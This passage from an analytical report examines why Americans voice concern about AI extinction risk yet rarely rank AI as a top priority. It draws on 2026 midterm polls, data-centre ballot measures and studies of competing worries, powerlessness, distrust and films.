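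SmarterArticles uses the march to argue that the September warnings changed what people believed but not what they did. But the march took place six months before the warnings, so it cannot show how people responded to them. The post also appeared only five weeks after Coxon resigned, which left little time for a movement to form.

The history of the anti-nuclear movement suggests that large protests about a danger to humanity are possible but can take decades to develop. About a million people rallied against nuclear weapons in New York in June 1982, nearly 37 years after Hiroshima. Unlike campaigners against advanced AI, these protesters could point to a disaster that had already happened.

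### The elections of November 2026

Few voters in the congressional elections of 3 November saw AI as the main issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. The remaining three in ten were split among all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI. The poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so sampling error is not a serious worry.

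Polls before the election gave the same impression. The economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote.

Votes are a poor measure of urgency, however, if the parties do not offer clear alternatives. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) found that 51% of adults in July 2026 said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Someone who thought AI was the most important issue in the world might have found no candidate who agreed, and so might have chosen a candidate based on health care instead.

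A few national politicians took clear positions. SmarterArticles describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced systems. They announced it on 3 September, before the warnings that month. President Trump said he was not concerned about extinction but worried that the country might not "win AI". Political spending is an even less reliable sign of what the public wants, because a handful of AI investors or worried billionaires can outspend many thousands of small donors.

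Voters had a more direct say on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems and other online services. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures in 10 states, almost all of which went against the industry. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are not clear evidence of opposition to AI itself.

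Those objections would apply equally to a data centre used only for video streaming. Concern about AI's environmental effects had also grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Blocking one building does little to slow AI, since the company can build in the next county. That move would solve the problem for a voter worried about bills or noise, but not for one worried about human extinction.

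Some people who fear advanced AI surely voted against data centres because that was the only AI question on their ballot. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 73% were concerned about human survival, but they may not have been the same people. A pollster could estimate how much AI itself affects opposition by telling one random group that a data centre is for AI and another that the same building is for ordinary websites.

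### Why so few people put AI first

The gap between concern and priority is also large for nuclear war, which suggests that its main cause is something these dangers have in common, rather than something specific to AI such as *The Terminator* or the reputation of AI companies. Part of the gap arises because a ranking forces people to choose.

The best-supported explanation is that people have **more pressing worries**. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 71% were concerned about being able to afford groceries, so at least 24% of adults both had that worry and thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. A year later, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reported that about eight in ten registered voters wanted the next Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same about ending the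 war with Iran. Coleman and colleagues got a similar result when they asked Americans to rank extinction against everyday issues such as health care and poverty.

But this explanation nearly restates the gap, because it leaves out why groceries seem more pressing than extinction. Personal experience is a plausible reason, since people see prices every week. Gallup's study of 107 countries concluded that day-to-day experiences and perceptions shape national concerns more than outside indicators do.

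An easing of economic worries may not lead more people to mention AI. Gallup found that the share of Americans naming an economic problem fell from 37% in May 2026 to 28% in July, while the share naming technology stayed below half a percent. One dip over two months is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who stop worrying about prices mostly turn to other current problems.

There is limited experimental evidence that **distance in time** affects how urgent people think a risk is. Yeager and colleagues showed that a question's time frame affects which problems people name, but the broader theory that distance makes people think more abstractly has done badly in recent replications. Neither line of research tested whether an earlier expected date makes people give AI more priority.

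People probably feel powerless about the risk, but the evidence is indirect. Americans told Coleman and colleagues that ordinary citizens could do much less than governments to prevent extinction. They may not expect much from governments either. In an AP-NORC poll, about two-thirds of adults had little confidence that the government would make progress on the country's important problems in 2026 (Daily Herald, 2025).

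Powerlessness cannot easily explain AI's low ranking, though. Ordinary people can do no more about inflation or the war with Iran than about AI, yet they still name both as important problems. Powerlessness better explains why so few people protest, since marching makes sense only to people who think it might help.

**Distrust of AI companies** could lead people to dismiss the companies' warnings as advertising for a powerful product, but it could also lead them to want regulation. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had little. One woman told YouGov that AI companies should have "no involvement" in decisions because profits would influence them. Only about a quarter of respondents in Politico's poll dismissed the warnings as marketing, so disbelief can hardly explain why everyone else gives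 AI low priority.

**Films** might make the danger seem like fantasy, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue. The experiments on films and pictures mostly measured support for AI or for particular weapons, so they do not show whether films affect how people rank AI against other problems. This explanation also doesn't easily explain The Argument's result. People who thought an AI catastrophe was fantasy should have called extinction unlikely, but a quarter of voters called it likely and still left AI out of their top two issues. However, some of them might have answered "likely" without believing it in the way they believe their rent is due.
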